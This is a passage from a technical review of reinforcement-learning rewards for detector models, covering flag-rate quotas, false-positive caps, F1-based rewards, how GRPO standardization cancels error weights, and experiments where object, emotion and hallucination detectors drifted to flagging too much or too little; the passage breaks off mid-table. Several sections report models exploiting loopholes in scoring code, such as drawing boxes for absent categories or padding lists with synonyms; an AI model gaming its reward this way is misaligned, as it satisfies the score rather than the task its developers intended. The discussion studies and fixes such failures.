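Developers can combine a cap and a floor into a band. Cotter and colleagues suggest leaving some margin between the two limits rather than requiring an exact rate, which makes the optimization easier. A band of 4% to 6% would suit a base rate of about 5%.

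Another option is to penalize the gap between the flag rate f and the base rate b, for instance by subtracting c(f − b)² from the average reward. Each extra flag then earns a subsidy of 2c(b − f), which shrinks as the gap closes. In the example, the detector needs a subsidy of 0.6 to flag any weak items, so it stops when the gap is 0.3/c. With c = 15, the detector stays at 3%, and with c = 60, it reaches 4.5%. The penalty always leaves some gap, whereas a multiplier grows until the gap closes.

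Goh and colleagues describe a related 2007 method, label regularization, which penalizes the difference between a model's average predicted probabilities and the class shares the developer expects. It needs a correction to avoid degenerate solutions.

### What a quota leaves open

A detector that flags 5% of items at random meets a 5% quota. At a base rate of 5%, its precision and recall are both 5%, and it catches 2.5 of the 50 bad items on average. Matching the flag rate to the base rate makes precision equal to recall, but only the reward for correct verdicts can make them high.

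A quota also assumes a stable base rate. If the share of bad items falls from 5% to 1%, a detector held to a 5% flag rate still flags 50 items in 1,000, of which at most 10 can be bad, so its precision can't exceed 20%. If the share rises to 10%, its recall can't exceed 50%.

A cap on the false-positive rate adapts better to changes in the base rate than a fixed flag rate does. Per 1,000 items, a detector with 50% recall and a 1% false-positive rate makes about 35 flags at a base rate of 5% and 15 at a base rate of 1%. Its precision still drops from 72% to 34%, but it doesn't have to flag extra clean items to meet a quota. However, the developer needs labels to measure the false-positive rate.

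Requiring a fixed number of flags also forces errors in small batches, because the number of bad items varies from batch to batch. A batch of 64 items at a 5% base rate contains 3.2 bad items on average, with a standard deviation of 1.7, and about 4% of batches contain none. If the developer requires exactly three flags per batch, even a perfect detector would have to raise at least one false alarm in the 37% of batches with fewer than three bad items and miss at least one bad item in the 40% with more than three. Its overall precision would be 81% and its recall 76%.

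The false-positive rate is even harder to measure on one batch. With 61 clean items, a single false alarm gives a rate of 1.6%, so a batch can't show whether a detector meets a cap of 1%. Measuring a rate near 1% with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points takes about 2,500 clean items. Sampling eight rollouts per item helps less than it seems to, because the detector tends to repeat its mistakes on the same item. The developer should therefore update the weight on false positives from a running average over many batches, or from a separate sample.

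In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) handle uncertain measurements by training a chat model on a deliberately pessimistic version of the constraint, then testing the finished model against an upper confidence bound. The same test would be strict for a detector, because even with no false alarms among 300 clean items, the 95% upper bound on the false-positive rate is about 1%.

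### When the data keep changing

*Online Classification with Specificity Constraints* (Bernstein, Mannor and Shimkin, 2010) studies a harder setting, with no training set and data that may change in any way. At each step, an algorithm chooses one of several existing classifiers and then learns the correct label. The goal is to keep the long-run average false-positive rate under a cap while matching the recall of the best fixed mixture of classifiers that, in hindsight, would have met the cap.

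Earlier work had shown that no algorithm can guarantee both in general. Bernstein and colleagues therefore allow the algorithm's recall to fall a fixed amount short of that of the best single classifier, chosen without regard to the cap. Their method meets this weaker goal and the cap for any data, provided that at least one classifier always stays under the cap.

The simulation uses two classifiers and caps the false-positive rate, the share of clean items wrongly flagged, at 30%. One classifier's rate can reach 40% and the other's 20%. The rule never chooses the riskier classifier with a probability above one half, which holds the overall rate to 30% even in the worst case. The allowed shortfall in recall is 15 percentage points. The simulated data alternate between periods in which the two classifiers perform alike and periods in which the riskier one catches every bad item but exceeds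 the cap.

Bernstein and colleagues compared their method with an algorithm that subtracts a fixed weight w for each false positive. At w = 1.1, the algorithm had higher recall than their method but broke the cap most of the time. At w = 1.4, it always met the cap but always had lower recall. At 1.3 and 1.33, it met the cap or nearly did, usually with lower recall. A small change in the weight determined whether the algorithm broke the cap or lost recall, and a developer would have had to know the right value in advance. However, the researchers designed the data to switch back and forth, so the simulation is little evidence of how fixed weights perform on stable data.

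### F1 as a moving set of payoffs

F1 is calculated over a whole data set, so a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which adds up rewards, can't maximize it directly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cost-Effective Medical Diagnosis* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem for a policy that chooses which laboratory tests to order before making a diagnosis. Because the clinical data were highly imbalanced, the researchers aimed for a high F1 rather than a low error rate, within a budget for tests. They turn F1 into shaped rewards and prove that their approach finds every policy with the best trade-off between F1 and testing cost. On three tasks, including predicting deaths from sepsis, they report state-of-the-art accuracy with up to 85% lower testing costs.

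A general method for maximizing ratios can replace F1 with per-item rewards. It starts with a guess F for the achievable F1. The detector receives 2 − 2F for each correct flag, −F for each false flag or miss, and 0 for passing a clean item. The total reward is positive exactly when the detector's F1 is higher than F. After the detector is trained on these rewards, its newly measured F1 replaces F and the process repeats.

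The decision threshold under these payoffs is F/2, which matches Lipton and colleagues' result. In the three-group example, flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.095 and a threshold of 4.8%. The detector should then flag only the strong and weak groups, which raises F1 to 0.44 and the threshold to 22%. At that threshold, only the strong group is worth flagging, which raises F1 to 0.50 and the threshold to 25%. That threshold leaves the same group flagged, so the search ends. Eban and colleagues use a different method but also find that maximizing F1 becomes weighted classification once two auxiliary quantities are fixed.

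### What GRPO does to weights and penalties

All the methods above change behaviour by changing payoffs, but GRPO doesn't use the payoffs directly because it standardizes rewards within each group of rollouts. The derivations below are original except where a paper is credited. They treat a single update and ignore the limit on step size and the small constant that some versions of GRPO add to the denominator when standardizing.

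**Batch-wide penalties.** Suppose the detector flags 12% of a batch, the target is 5%, and the developer subtracts the difference, 0.07, from every reward. The mean reward of each group also falls by 0.07, so every advantage stays the same. Multiplying the penalty by a larger number doesn't change this. A penalty affects the model only if it differs between rollouts on the same prompt, so the developer needs to subtract it only from the rollouts that flag.

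**Error weights.** A yes/no detector earns only two different rewards on any one prompt, one for the right verdict and one for the wrong verdict. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, give the advantages for a group with n⁺ correct and n⁻ wrong rollouts:

correct: √(n⁻/n⁺), wrong: −√(n⁺/n⁻).

The derivation uses rewards of +1 and −1, but any two rewards give the same result as long as the correct verdict earns more. In the earlier example with six of eight rollouts correct, the advantages stay at +0.58 and −1.73 whether a correct verdict earns 1 point, 0.5 or 19.

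This fixes the decision threshold at a 50% chance that an item is bad. Take a set of items that the detector can't tell apart and flags with equal probability. When it flags one of them in k of G rollouts, the update raises the probability of flagging if the item is bad and lowers it if the item is clean, with a strength proportional to √(k(G − k)) in both cases. The two effects balance when half the items are bad.

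Under GRPO, a yes/no detector therefore has a threshold of 50% for any rewards that meet Elkan's two conditions. If a developer sets the reward for a catch at 19 points to get a threshold of 5%, the threshold is still 50%. The changing rewards used to optimize F1 cancel in the same way.

Subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of every rollout that flags does create a difference within the group. But under the accuracy reward, as long as λ is below 1, a correct flag still gets a higher reward than a miss, and a false alarm still gets a lower reward than a correct pass, so the ranking and the advantages stay the same. Once λ exceeds 1, flagging a bad item gets a lower reward than missing it, and every update pushes against flagging.

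The multiplier then works like a switch that turns on when it passes 1. With a flag rate of 12%, a cap of 5% and a step size of 0.1, the multiplier rises by 0.007 per update, so it has no effect for more than 140 updates. After that, training pushes the detector towards flagging nothing until its flag rate falls below the cap and the multiplier drops back below 1. If the detector has stopped flagging in every rollout by then, it does not start again.

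A detector that returns spans has more than two possible rewards on a faulty answer, so the cancellation is only partial. Suppose four of eight rollouts on a faulty answer return an empty list and earn 0, and the others earn F1 scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. After standardization, each empty list gets −0.85 and the other four average +0.85. The list that earned 0.2 gets −0.17, even though it was better than an empty list.

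When a clean answer gets four empty lists and four false alarms, their advantages are +1 and −1 respectively, even if the developer cuts the reward for a correct empty list from 1 to 0.5. Su and colleagues also observe that standardization would undo a smaller reward for the empty case.

The earlier threshold for returning a list, e / (e + s), therefore doesn't hold under GRPO. With a reward of 1 for the empty case and an average F1 of 0.5, that formula gives 67%, while the standardized advantages in this example give about 54%. GRPO weakens the incentive to return an empty list but doesn't remove it, because F1 scores vary on faulty answers, which increases the standard deviation for those answers.

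Other reward terms can also break the exact cancellation. If some rollouts lose points for bad formatting, the group has more than two reward levels and the size of the error weights again has some effect, but this is not a reliable way to set a threshold.

### Ways to get the weights through

The most direct fix is to apply the weights after standardization. If the developer multiplies the advantages on clean items by a and those on bad items by g, the threshold for a yes/no detector becomes a / (a + g). Su and colleagues halve the advantages on clean answers, which would give a threshold of one third for yes/no verdicts.

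Alternatively, the developer can subtract the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. The pushes on bad and clean items are then proportional to the reward differences, and the threshold formula holds again. When Su and colleagues tried this, recall was 45.8% with a reward of 1 for a correct empty list and 52.3% with a reward of 0.1, so the size of the reward now affected the model.

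Leaving out the division also reduces the relative influence of rare events. If only one of eight rollouts flags a bad item, that rollout's advantage is 2.65 times that of a correct flag in an evenly split group with the division, but only 1.75 times without it. A detector that has almost stopped flagging may therefore recover more slowly without the division.

A compromise is to subtract each group's mean but divide by a standard deviation taken over the whole batch. Every prompt then has the same divisor, which preserves the relative weights. This follows from the algebra and is not an experimental result.

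*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) offers another way to apply a penalty on flags. It standardizes the reward and each penalty separately within the group, then combines them using the multipliers. Applied to a yes/no detector with an accuracy reward, this restores the threshold of (1 + λ)/2, where λ is the weight on the flag penalty divided by the weight on the reward. For example, with a weight of 0.2 on the flag penalty and 0.8 on the reward, the advantages on bad items shrink to 60% of those on clean items, and the threshold is 62.5%. Error weights inside the reward still cancel when the reward is standardized.

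The table shows the resulting thresholds for a yes/no detector.

| Training rule | 19 points for a catch, minus one for a false alarm | Accuracy reward with a price of 0.5 per flag |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs as written | 5% | 75% |
| Standard GRPO | 50% | 50% |
| No division by the standard deviation | 5% | 75% |
| One standard deviation for the whole batch | 5% | 75% |
| Reward and flag cost standardized separately | 50% | 75% |
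| Advantages scaled by class | 5% if bad items count 19 times as much | 75% if clean items count three times as much |

These repairs don't help when the penalty is the same for every rollout in the batch. If the algorithm subtracts the group mean, they also don't help when every rollout in a group gives the same verdict.

Wang and colleagues propose a further change to GRPO that removes the dependence on how many rollouts in a group are correct. They are concerned with lucky guesses on questions with few possible answers, and a yes/no verdict is an extreme case. But their method keeps only the sign of the reward and discards its size, so it would also cancel error weights.

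### Evidence from language models

A single search of preprints, which may have missed some, found no paper from 2025 or 2026 that trains a language-model detector under an explicit limit on its flag rate or false-positive rate. In related work, *Safety Through Reasoning* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien, NVIDIA, 2025) tried GRPO on a fine-tuned content-safety model, using examples that such a model classified correctly only some of the time. F1 on harmful items improved on some tasks, but the overall score fell. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) uses a constraint that a chat model should not refuse safe prompts, but it relies on supervised fine-tuning.

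The best available evidence on constraints under GRPO therefore comes from Girgis and colleagues, who tested other tasks. Their costs are yes/no events, such as collisions, and their method limits the rates of these events, so it would carry over to flags without much change. They prove that combining reward and cost before standardizing changes the effective weight of each cost to its multiplier times its standard deviation, divided by the standard deviation of the combined signal.

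In the simplest experiment, an agent crosses a 10-by-10 grid to reach a goal, and may step on lava or run its battery low in at most 1% of cases. With the signals combined before standardization, both rates dropped close to zero early in training and stayed there, even though the multipliers were small. With the signals standardized separately, the rates rose towards the permitted 1%, and results varied less across five repeated runs.

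The formula suggests how a small multiplier can have such a large effect. If all rollouts in a group earn the same reward, only the penalty varies, and dividing by the standard deviation scales it up to full strength. The same would happen to a detector rewarded only for catches and given a tiny penalty per flag. On clean items, a penalty of 0.001 would produce the same advantages as a penalty of 0.5. Combining the signals before normalizing can thus make a penalty far too strong on some items while it has no effect on others.

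Girgis and colleagues also trained a model to plan driving routes, with a target of 99% for each safety requirement. On real scenes, standardizing the signals separately gave an overall driving score of 0.774, and combining them first gave 0.743. The plans stayed within the drivable area 92.8% and 88.7% of the time, respectively, both below the target. On harder synthetic scenes, the driving scores were 0.516 and 0.436. PPO, an older algorithm that uses a learned estimate of expected reward as its baseline, scored 0.737 on the real scenes and 0.536 on the synthetic ones with the same constraints.

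A third test, on school mathematics problems, rewarded short answers and imposed correctness as a constraint. The 7-billion-parameter model got 88.7% of answers right when the two signals were standardized separately and 73.1% when they were combined before standardization. The second version's answers were less than half as long, so it had traded correctness for brevity. A detector that gives up recall to avoid penalties for flagging would fail in much the same way, but nobody appears to have run that experiment.

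## Experiments in which detectors learned to flag too much

A detector can maximize a reward that counts only recall by flagging everything. Several research groups have seen models drift toward flagging everything during training, usually because the scoring code didn't count some kinds of error. Most documented cases involve detectors that return lists, such as boxes around objects or words for emotions, where the model can always add another entry.

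### An object detector that named every category

Shen and colleagues describe the most detailed case. They started from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters that takes images and text as input. Each prompt contained an image and a list of objects to find, and the model answered with labelled boxes, or with "None" if it found nothing. The training images came from D³, a data set that pairs pictures with written descriptions of objects. The researchers added one to three descriptions from other images to each prompt, so the model regularly had to recognise that a listed object was absent.

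The reward was mean average precision, or mAP. To compute it, a program checks whether each predicted box overlaps an annotated box of the same category enough. It measures overlap as intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. For each category, it ranks the predicted boxes by the model's confidence and calculates precision and recall after each one. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mAP is its mean over the categories. The standard version also averages over several IoU thresholds, while a variant called AP50 requires an IoU of only 50%.

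Suppose an image contains three dogs and the model lists four boxes, of which only the third is wrong. Precision is 1 when the model finds the first and second dogs and 3/4 when it finds the third. The average precision is (1 + 1 + 0.75) / 3, or 0.92.

Shen and colleagues used the official scoring code for COCO, a standard collection of photographs with 80 object categories. When scoring a single image, this code skips every category that has no annotated box in that image. If the prompt asks for dogs, bicycles and umbrellas but the image contains only dogs, the code ignores any boxes labelled "bicycle". Because the model is rewarded for correctly boxing a bicycle but not penalized for drawing a bicycle box when the image has none, the decision threshold is 0%.

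Average precision can also stay the same when the model adds extra boxes in categories that are present. In the dog example, adding eight wrong boxes at the end of the list leaves the score at 0.92, because recall is already complete. Ordinary detectors put doubtful boxes last by giving them low confidence. This model gives no confidence scores, and the researchers set every score to 1 for testing. If the reward code does the same and breaks ties by the order of boxes in the answer, extra boxes at the end don't lower the reward. That would explain one of their examples, in which the model repeated many boxes, right and wrong, and still got a relatively high mAP.

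With AP50 as the reward, the model's answers grew much longer during training, especially when the researchers left out the penalty for drifting away from the starting model. They concluded that the model was listing as many categories as it could.

### A penalty for surplus boxes

Their solution was to multiply mAP by

min(1, number of annotated boxes / number of predicted boxes).

If an image has three annotated boxes and the model predicts 12, the factor is 0.25, so even a perfect mAP earns only 0.25.

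Shen and colleagues compared the rewards on a version of COCO that leaves out categories with more than ten boxes. The test prompts listed all 80 categories. The last column below is an estimate based on the ratio of recall to precision, assuming both were calculated over all boxes pooled together.

| Training | mAP | Precision | Recall | Boxes drawn per 100 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2 | 56.1 | 33.8 | 60 |
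| Supervised | 18.5 | 53.2 | 39.4 | 74 |
| AP50 reward | 11.4 | 45.3 | 31.9 | 70 |
| mAP reward | 11.8 | 46.0 | 33.3 | 72 |
| mAP reward with count penalty | 21.1 | 67.3 | 43.8 | 65 |

Using mAP as the training reward lowered the model's mAP on the test. The reward calculates mAP for one image at a time, so the code can ignore false bicycle detections in an image that has no bicycles. The test calculates mAP over the whole data set, which does contain bicycles, so every false bicycle detection counts.

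By the estimate in the table, the untrained model drew about 34 correct and 26 wrong boxes per 100 objects. After training with the plain mAP reward, it drew 33 correct and 39 wrong, so it drew more boxes without finding more objects. With the penalty, it drew 44 correct and 21 wrong. That is more boxes in total than the untrained model drew, so the improvement didn't come simply from drawing fewer. Shen and colleagues say the penalised model began to reason about which objects were present before drawing any boxes.

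The estimate also suggests that the model trained on plain mAP drew fewer boxes than there were objects in the test images. It flagged too much compared with the untrained model, but far from everything. The evidence for very long lists comes from the training curves and individual examples.

The sources disagree on the exact figures. The paper's text gives the penalised model a precision of 57.6, which would be barely better than no training, but every table that includes this model on COCO gives 67.3. A summary by Om AI Lab, the group behind the model, gives its mAP as 20.1 rather than 21.1. Even with the lower figures, the penalised reward beats the plain mAP reward by 11.6 points of precision and 8.3 points of mAP.

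A second benchmark, OVDEval, includes deliberately misleading requests for absent objects. The untrained model scored 25.5 overall, the model trained with the plain mAP reward scored 21.7, and the one trained with the penalised reward scored 31.0. But on the part that tests negation, that last model scored 37.7, slightly below the untrained model's 38.7.

The count penalty did not always prevent a loss of precision. When Shen and colleagues trained on COCO instead of D³, apparently with the same penalised reward, precision fell to 48.4 and mAP to 12.6, both lower than without training. They suggest that COCO's one-word categories encourage less careful reasoning than D³'s full descriptions.

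The factor stays at 1 however few boxes the model predicts, but missing objects still lowers mAP. If the model finds three of 12 objects and predicts no other boxes, mAP is 0.25, the factor is 1 and the reward is 0.25. The model gets the same reward if it predicts 12 boxes when there are three objects and ranks the three correct boxes first.

Shen and colleagues observed that precision improved more than recall at all three model sizes they trained, and attributed this to the penalty, which makes the model more cautious about drawing boxes.

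| Model size | Precision before and after | Recall before and after | Boxes per 100 objects before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 56.1 → 67.3 | 33.8 → 43.8 | 60 → 65 |
| 7 billion | 54.7 → 74.5 | 33.4 → 41.2 | 61 → 55 |
| 32 billion | 57.3 → 74.0 | 47.6 → 48.7 | 83 → 66 |

Recall still rose in every case, but by only about one point for the largest model, whose estimated number of boxes fell by a fifth. The comparison doesn't show how much of the drop in boxes came from the penalty, because the researchers trained the two larger models only with the penalised reward.

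### Emotion words that cost nothing

*AffectGPT-R1* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in a model that lists the emotions of the person in a video clip. The model can use any words, so the scorer has to match words that mean the same thing. The scorer first reduces different forms of a word to one, so that "happier" becomes "happy", and then merges synonyms such as "happy" and "joyful". Finally, it merges the words into larger groups using an emotion wheel, a diagram that places specific emotions under broader ones.

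The scorer then removes duplicates, compares the predicted groups with the annotated groups and calculates an F1 score. It repeats this with five different emotion wheels and averages the results. This score penalizes some false flags, because naming a wrong group lowers precision. But adding another word from a group already on the list doesn't lower the score. If the correct label is "happy", the answers "happy" and "happy, joyful, happier" both get full marks.

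Lian and colleagues first trained the model on 31,327 clips with largely automatic labels, then used GRPO on 1,000 clips labelled by people. During reinforcement learning, the model began to produce long lists of emotion words. They explain that synonyms don't affect the score, while more words may raise the chance of matching a correct label. Using five emotion wheels to group the words may add to this incentive, because two words in the same group on one wheel can be in different groups on another.

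Each of the three tested penalties multiplies the score by a factor below 1 when the model lists more words than the annotators did. The table gives the factor when the model lists 12 words and there are three correct labels, along with the score on a test set of 532 clips.

| Penalty | Factor for a list that is too long | 12 words, 3 labels | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 68.39 |
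| Strict | 1 / (surplus words + 1) | 0.10 | 67.44 |
| Proportional | labels / words | 0.25 | 67.79 |
| Logarithmic | log(labels) / log(words) | 0.44 | 68.05 |

The proportional penalty is the same formula that Shen and colleagues used for boxes. All three penalties stopped the overlong lists, although Lian and colleagues report this only as a yes or no, without the lengths. They also report that the strict penalty degraded the reward, so they recommend the other two. An earlier model trained without reinforcement learning scored 62.52, so every penalty preserved most of the improvement.

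The model without a penalty has the highest test score because the test, like the reward, does not count surplus words. In the object detection experiment, the test counted errors that the reward missed, so the problem showed in the scores. Here the researchers could see it only by reading the answers. The scores also differ by less than one point on 532 clips, which is too little to show which penalty is best.

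The logarithmic penalty is the most lenient of the three when there are three or more correct labels, but the harshest when there is only one. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so listing two words for a clip with one label earns no reward, whereas the other two penalties would halve it. Adding 1 to both counts before taking the logarithms would avoid this problem.

### Recall rewards before GRPO

The false bicycles and the extra synonyms both appear because the scorer leaves certain entries out of its count, and the model learns to produce more of them. Developers had encountered this risk before they began to use GRPO. In *Tuning computer vision models with task rewards*, Pinto, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2023) trained an object detector to maximize recall. For each image, the model earned one point per object found and lost 0.3 for every box that matched an object it had already found.

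The experiment used REINFORCE, an older algorithm. For each image, the model samples two answers, and the update makes the first more likely if its reward was higher than the second's and less likely if it was lower. Since the algorithm doesn't divide by a standard deviation, the rewards keep their intended weights. If a box will either find a new object or repeat an old one, drawing it raises the expected reward when the chance of a new object is above 0.3/1.3, or 23%. The reward doesn't penalize boxes that match nothing.

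Average recall rose from 54.4% to 68.4%. The metric allows up to 100 boxes per image and does not penalize boxes that match nothing. Pinto and colleagues give no precision or mAP for this model, so its false alarm rate is unknown. The output format limited the model to 100 boxes, since it could write 600 tokens and each box took six (four coordinates, a label and a confidence score). Pinto and colleagues expected average recall to suit retrieval applications, where a long list may be acceptable.

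The same group also trained for mAP, using a refined version of the recall reward and a separate supervised loss that taught the model to estimate how well each box fitted. This raised mAP from 39.2% to 54.3%. Extra boxes do less damage in such a system because the model can give them low confidence and rank them last. Shen and colleagues' detector had no confidence scores, so it could not rank its boxes this way.

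For a related task, dividing an image into labelled regions, Pinto and colleagues subtracted 0.3 from the reward for every predicted region that matched nothing. If a matched region earns 0.8 on average, the model should add a region only when the region's chance of matching is above 0.3/1.1, or 27%. The standard quality score rose from 43.1 to 46.1, and the tuned model appeared to make fewer incoherent predictions, especially for small objects. They did not compare this model with one tuned without the penalty. They warn that a model may exploit weaknesses in a reward's definition.

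### Penalizing both extra and missing boxes

*SpatialThinker* (2025) describes another model that learned to draw too many boxes. It answered questions about where things are in an image, and part of its reward depended on how accurately it located objects. Drawing many boxes with slightly different coordinates raised that part of the reward, but the model listed objects that weren't there and answered the questions poorly. The researchers added a reward that falls in proportion to the relative error in the number of objects and relations, whether the model lists too many or too few.

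*Artemis* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses two penalties in its reward for object detection. The reward starts as the average of three scores, for box position, labels and F1. This average is multiplied by two factors. The first is the smaller of the true and predicted object counts divided by the larger, and the second is recall, the share of true objects that the model found.

This reward penalizes missed objects more than surplus boxes. Suppose an image contains ten objects and the model finds five of them with perfectly placed boxes and no false alarms. F1 is 0.67, and the three scores average 0.89. Multiplying by 0.5 for the count and 0.5 for the misses gives a reward of 0.22. If the model instead finds all ten but adds ten false boxes, the average is still 0.89 if the position and label scores cover only matched boxes. The miss penalty no longer applies, so the reward is 0.44.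 Shen and colleagues' reward is 0.5 in both cases if the correct boxes come first.

On the full COCO validation set, Sun and colleagues report an mAP of 31.0 and an average recall of 46.6 for their model. In their own test of Shen and colleagues' model, it scored 21.6 and 33.2, compared with 15.4 and 29.8 for the untrained model. That gain supports the finding that training with the one-sided penalty improves the model. The higher scores of Sun and colleagues' model are only weak evidence that two penalties are better than one, because they trained it on COCO images and first gave it 80,000 supervised examples.

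Their ablation doesn't isolate the penalties either, because it switches the whole detection reward on or off, including the part that checks the format. A model rewarded only for locating a single described object reached an mAP of 27.5, and adding the detection reward raised this to 30.7. The penalties can therefore account for only part of that 3.2-point gain.

*Artemis* also uses a reward that doesn't penalize extra entries. Before answering a question about a single object, the model lists the objects it identifies as relevant and earns points for each one that matches an annotation. Sun and colleagues noticed that the model tended to list many candidates, so they counted a match only if the candidate's box overlapped the annotation by at least 80% and its label was very similar. This makes poor guesses less likely to earn points, but wrong guesses still aren't penalized.

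Other published rewards build the penalty into the score for each match. In *VideoSeg-R1* (2025), one reward adds 1/max(N, K) for every sufficiently accurate match, where N is the number of true boxes and K the number predicted. The total is the number of matches divided by the larger of N and K, which equals the lower of precision and recall. A long list of boxes therefore can't score well on recall alone, nor a short one on precision alone.

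*FishDetector-R1* (2025), a system for counting fish in underwater images, uses a harsher rule. The model earns 1 point if its stated total is exactly right and loses 1 otherwise, so it loses as much for being off by one fish as for being off by 20. The reward also includes terms for detection accuracy, for agreement between the stated total and the number of detections, and for avoiding repetition.

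*RT-RMOT* (2026) trains a model to locate objects in paired colour and thermal images, and changes the reward in stages. Early rewards encourage the model to produce detections. A later reward emphasises precise location and stops extra candidate boxes from raising the score. This order might help a detector that finds very little at first, because it must produce some correct boxes before training can reinforce them.

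### When the detector doesn't know the count

All the count penalties use the true number of entries, which the developer knows during training. The detector has to estimate that number from the image, both in training and in use, so count penalties can favour odd choices when the detector is unsure.

Suppose a model trained with the reward of Shen and colleagues has found two of the three dogs in an image and is unsure about the third. Adding a third box carries no penalty even if it is wrong, because the list is still no longer than the true count. If that box is wrong, a fourth is worth adding only if it has at least an 89% chance of being right. The penalty for a guess therefore jumps once the list reaches the true count, which the model isn't given.

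Now suppose an image contains either two or six objects, with equal probability, and the model can't tell which. The model has six candidate boxes. If there are two objects, the first two boxes are right, and if there are six, all six are. The table shows the expected reward, assuming perfect position and label scores for every match.

| Boxes listed | Count penalty of Shen and colleagues | Both penalties of Sun and colleagues |
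|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

Listing four boxes, the average number of objects, is the worst of these options under both rewards. Shen and colleagues' reward is the same for the short and long lists, while Sun and colleagues' reward is higher for the long one. So when the evidence is ambiguous, a penalty that appears to keep the number of flags close to the truth can favour a list that is too long or too short.

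A fixed penalty for each false box avoids this dependence on the total. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026), which trains a detector for crowded scenes, subtracts 1 for every missed object and α for every false box. An extra box raises the expected reward if its chance of being right is above α/(1 + α). In the example with two or six objects, the long list gets the higher reward if α is below 1 and the short list does if α is above 1, so the developer decides which error matters more by setting α.

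GRPO also preserves the ratio between these weights better than the ratio between error weights on yes/no verdicts. Missed objects and false boxes occur in answers to the same prompt, so dividing by the group's standard deviation scales both penalties by the same factor. *Controllable Multi-label Video Safety Detection via Adaptive Tversky Policy Optimization* (2026) likewise uses separate weights for precision and recall errors, in a GRPO-trained detector that can give a video several safety labels. This worked better than an all-or-nothing reward for the exact set of labels.

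*Falcon Perception-HD* also shows how much the right penalty depends on the data. In crowded scenes the model tended to draw too few boxes, and stronger penalties for false boxes worked less well. Shen and colleagues removed crowded categories from their COCO test because models like theirs generally struggle with recall, so their ablation can't show whether the penalty would make the detector miss more objects in a crowd. It also doesn't test a model trained on sparse images and then used on crowded ones, where a learned tendency to report few objects could do the most harm.

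Images with nothing to find are another problem for these rewards. Shen and colleagues multiply mAP by a count penalty that would reduce the reward for any box on such an image to zero, but mAP is undefined there. Deria and colleagues state in their appendix that every answer from their medical detector earns 0.5 if the image has no annotated findings, whether the model draws ten boxes or none. GRPO learns from differences in reward between answers, so these identical rewards can't teach the detector to leave a healthy scan unmarked. Their optional penalties for missed and surplus boxes on other images are also zero by default.

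## Experiments in which span detectors learned to flag too little

The object detectors and emotion taggers listed too much because their rewards ignored some wrong entries. An F1 reward on spans counts every wrongly marked character, and hallucination detectors trained on it have drifted towards marking too little. Su and colleagues at National Taiwan University and Apple give the most detailed account of this. They presented their method, RL4HS, at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026.

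### Why an empty list is the easier answer

The RAGTruth data contain summaries of documents, answers to questions about retrieved passages, and short articles written from structured data about a business. One article says that a restaurant offers outdoor seating, free Wi-Fi, takeout and catering services, but the restaurant's data contain no entry for catering. The untrained model returned an empty list for this article, but the trained detector returned "catering services".

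If the annotators marked exactly those two words (17 characters), a detector that returns the whole 86-character sentence earns an F1 of 0.33, and one that returns only "catering" earns 0.64, although both found the error. On a clean article, the correct output is an empty list, which earns the full reward of 1 because it has no boundaries to get wrong.

Su and colleagues measured the effect on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an untrained model with 7 billion parameters. They sampled answers, calculated the GRPO advantages and averaged them separately for empty and non-empty lists. Empty lists had the higher average advantage on all three tasks.

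A detector can learn to flag too little even when half the texts are faulty. Suppose four of the eight rollouts in a group are empty lists. On a clean text, the empty lists get an advantage of +1 and the others −1. On a faulty text, if three of the non-empty lists miss the fault completely and the fourth earns an F1 of 0.6, the empty lists get −0.38 and the non-empty lists average +0.38. Across the two texts, an empty list averages +0.31 and a non-empty one −0.31.

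If all four non-empty lists had matched the fault exactly, their advantages would have been +1 and those of the empty lists −1, so neither kind of answer would be favored overall. The preference for empty lists in this example therefore comes entirely from the difficulty of locating the fault. With the example's actual advantages, a weak detector gains from listing something only if the text has at least a 73% chance of being faulty.

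Training on more clean texts than faulty ones would also push a detector towards flagging nothing, but Su and colleagues had given the faulty texts extra weight so that the two classes counted equally.

### Halving the advantages on clean texts

The paper's remedy, Class-Aware Policy Optimization (CAPO), halves the advantages on clean texts after standardization. In the example above, this shrinks the advantages on the clean text to +0.5 and −0.5 and lowers the average advantage of an empty list from +0.31 to +0.06.

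The right factor depends on how well the detector locates faults. A factor of 0.5 lowers the weak detector's threshold for listing something from 73% to 57%. For the better detector in the earlier example, whose lists had F1 scores between 0.2 and 0.8, it lowers the threshold from 54% to 37%. A fixed factor could therefore be too weak early in training and too strong later. Su and colleagues chose 0.5 based on its results on validation data.

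The table gives their averages over the three tasks for the 7-billion-parameter model. The last column is an estimate from the ratio of recall to precision.

| Training | F1 | Precision | Recall | Characters marked per 100 that annotators marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, with written reasoning | 16.2 | 26.2 | 12.3 | 47 |
| Supervised | 50.1 | 54.1 | 47.0 | 87 |
| GRPO | 54.2 | 64.9 | 47.3 | 73 |
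| CAPO | 55.9 | 62.9 | 51.2 | 81 |

Plain GRPO ended with almost the same recall as supervised training, so its drift toward flagging too little was partial. Recall must have risen steeply before the fall shown in the training curves, because Su and colleagues started reinforcement learning directly from the untrained model, whose recall was 12.3%. They kept the checkpoint that did best on validation data, so the table may not show how far recall would have fallen with more training.

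The GRPO model is a better detector than the supervised model because it has the same recall and nearly 11 points more precision. But it probably still marks too little text to get its best score on the test metric. Lipton and colleagues' result implies that a detector whose best F1 is about 0.54 should mark any text that is at least 27% likely to be unsupported.

The individual tasks differ.

| Task | Faulty share of training texts before reweighting | Recall: supervised | Recall: GRPO | Recall: CAPO | F1: GRPO | F1: CAPO |
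|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 31% | 38.2 | 40.9 | 42.3 | 51.2 | 50.9 |
| Question answering | 32% | 51.4 | 52.1 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 56.4 |
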